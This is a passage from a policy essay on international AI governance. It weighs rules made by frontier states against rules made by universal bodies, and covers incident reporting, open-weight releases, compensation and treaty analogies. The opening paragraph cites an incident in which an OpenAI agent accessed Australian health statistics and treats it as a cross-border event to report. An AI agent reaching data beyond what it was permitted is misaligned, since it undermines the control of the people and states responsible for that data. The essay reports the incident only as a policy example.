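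An AI body could adapt the health regulations' test for when a state must report an event. A state must notify the organization within 24 hours of assessing an event if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. When an OpenAI agent accessed Australian health statistics, the event was plainly unusual and had already crossed a border. Under a similar AI rule, the United States would have had to report it as soon as American officials had assessed it, whereas the incident channel with China concerns only Washington and Beijing.

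Compliance is the weak point, because a government that reported a dangerous AI model could see other countries ban its companies' products. Something similar happened in November 2021, when South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa within days.

A rule could send most states only a short warning of an attack. This would address another argument for a small channel, that if all 193 governments learned how an attack worked, criminals would soon know too. The Paris signatories have not agreed on such a rule, though they saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

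### Restrictions on releasing weights

If all states decided the rules on model weights by majority vote, protection against misuse would probably weaken. In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions and includes every member state, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). The sponsors warned against a few companies and states monopolizing AI and called for wider access for developing countries (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

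The vote is an imperfect measure of opinion on access. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural, and the EU complained that the draft pre-empted another UN process. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poor countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue. Still, China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to the Russian regional site 72news.ru. A majority that objects to monopoly is unlikely to ban free downloads.

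Poorer states have good reason to want open weights. A hospital in Lusaka can run a downloaded model on its own computers, and no foreign company or government can cut off its access. The same hospital would have to treat the victims if somebody used a downloaded model to make a pathogen. Whether a ban on open weights would help its patients depends on how dangerous the released models are, which only testing can establish.

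The holders would also struggle to write this rule. On 16 November the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect sensitive technologies, supply chains, software and knowledge, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). These commitments concern keeping technology safe from others, and would do little about a company that chose to publish its own weights, as China's leading developers do. American policy is unsettled too. Chesterman notes that the Trump administration withdrew the Biden chip plan, which also controlled exports of the weights of certain closed models.

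*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine safety, and discusses the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. States that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology under inspection. Under a similar bargain for AI, developers could publish the weights of models below a danger threshold and give foreign hospitals and universities supervised access to stronger ones.

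The offer would lose value quickly, though, because people can copy technical knowledge, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out. A government that expects to download an equivalent model within a year has little reason to accept inspections in exchange for access now.

### Emergency response and compensation

Capability holders accepted a strong duty to compensate in the case of space launches. In the 1960s a UN committee of 28 states, most of which had never launched a satellite, began drafting a treaty on damage from space objects. The General Assembly endorsed it in 1971 by 93 votes to none, and both superpowers joined. Under the treaty, a state that launches an object is liable for the damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada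 in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

The two superpowers could accept this because the damage was likely to be small and easy to trace. Nuclear accidents were a harder case. The Soviet Union belonged to no nuclear liability treaty and paid other countries nothing for Chernobyl. A pandemic engineered with an AI model would be more like Chernobyl, or harder still, since investigators might never find out which model the culprit had used.

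The states that hold the capability would therefore probably avoid an open-ended duty to pay for damage. The Paris signatories agreed that law should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders, but partly to give AI companies "legal certainty". A universal body would promise more compensation but might not deliver it. Pledges to the climate loss and damage fund, for example, are far below the estimated needs. Money collected before a disaster, perhaps through a levy on large training runs, would be more reliable, but the states hosting the developers would have to agree to collect it.

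Compensation also does nothing for people whom a catastrophe kills, so this rule can only supplement the other four.

### Patterns in the cases

Small groups moved faster when the rule required little of their members. The United States and China needed about four months to agree on an incident channel, and a few leaders at Copenhagen reached a deal in a day after two years of universal talks had failed to produce one. But the 17 members of the Major Economies Forum could not agree on a global emissions target for 2050. Universal bodies have also acted quickly after a shock, as they did with the Chernobyl convention. Chesterman thinks major changes in international institutions need a crisis, which is discouraging because a rule against catastrophic AI risk is meant to prevent one.

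Affected outsiders raised ambition most often when members were setting goals. Island states got the 1.5°C warming goal into the Paris Agreement, and Vanuatu obtained a court opinion on climate change that the largest emitters had not wanted. In April 1954, after fallout from an American nuclear test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. The nuclear powers took nine years to agree on a partial ban. In each case, the states that had to change their behaviour decided how much to change it.

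In broad bodies, outsiders have weakened safety rules when they saw safety as competing with development. The co-chairs of the Geneva Dialogue found agreement on access and skills but not on any duty for developers, and the Kyoto Protocol gave large developing countries no targets. Those who hold the capability have weakened rules too. The White House accord sets no risk level at which a company must stop, and the three nuclear powers exempted their own underground tests from their test ban. Broad bodies give up safety for access, while bodies of capability holders give it up for a lead over rivals.

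Excluded states caused the most trouble when they had the capability or were about to get it. France and China took no part in the 1963 test-ban talks and refused to sign the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. India built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty until richer countries agreed to create a fund. Fairness aside, a small group making rules for frontier AI therefore risks more by leaving out the next state to gain the capability than by leaving out one with no prospect of training a frontier model.

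### The case for worldwide reach and the case for the frontier states

Chesterman thinks the best argument for wider involvement is perhaps that a regime must be global to be effective. He compares AI to climate change and pandemics, and to terrorism and cybercrime, where offenders can move or hide their location. The World Internet Conference similarly argues that models and data cross borders, so one country's rules cannot contain them and no country can escape the effects. It wants a framework centred on the UN.

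The opposing argument is that a regime without the frontier states regulates nothing. Chesterman's account of the talks on autonomous weapons supports this, since governments better able to deploy such weapons were generally less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The American delegate said her country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The UN can study AI despite this opposition, but it cannot limit American training runs without American consent.

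Both arguments can be true, because they concern who must comply with a rule, not who should vote on it. A training limit fails today if the United States or China stays out, and later if a newly capable state does.

Nobody has tested either argument on frontier training. As of early December 2026, no binding international rule limits it. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of very large models, but sets no ceiling on training. The evidence for a limit therefore comes from analogies, and the most common one, with nuclear weapons, has known flaws. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the criticism that governments lack the kind of consensus on AI's dangers that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

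Supporters reply that strong regimes can start weak. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the nuclear agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its inspections are now extensive and widely respected. Chesterman describes a different route in human rights, where many governments joined at the start but took on only light obligations. Capability holders could follow the nuclear route and a universal body the human rights one, but both are slow. The nuclear agency took about ten years to move from its first safeguards to comprehensive ones, while the best downloadable AI models are only months behind the best closed ones.
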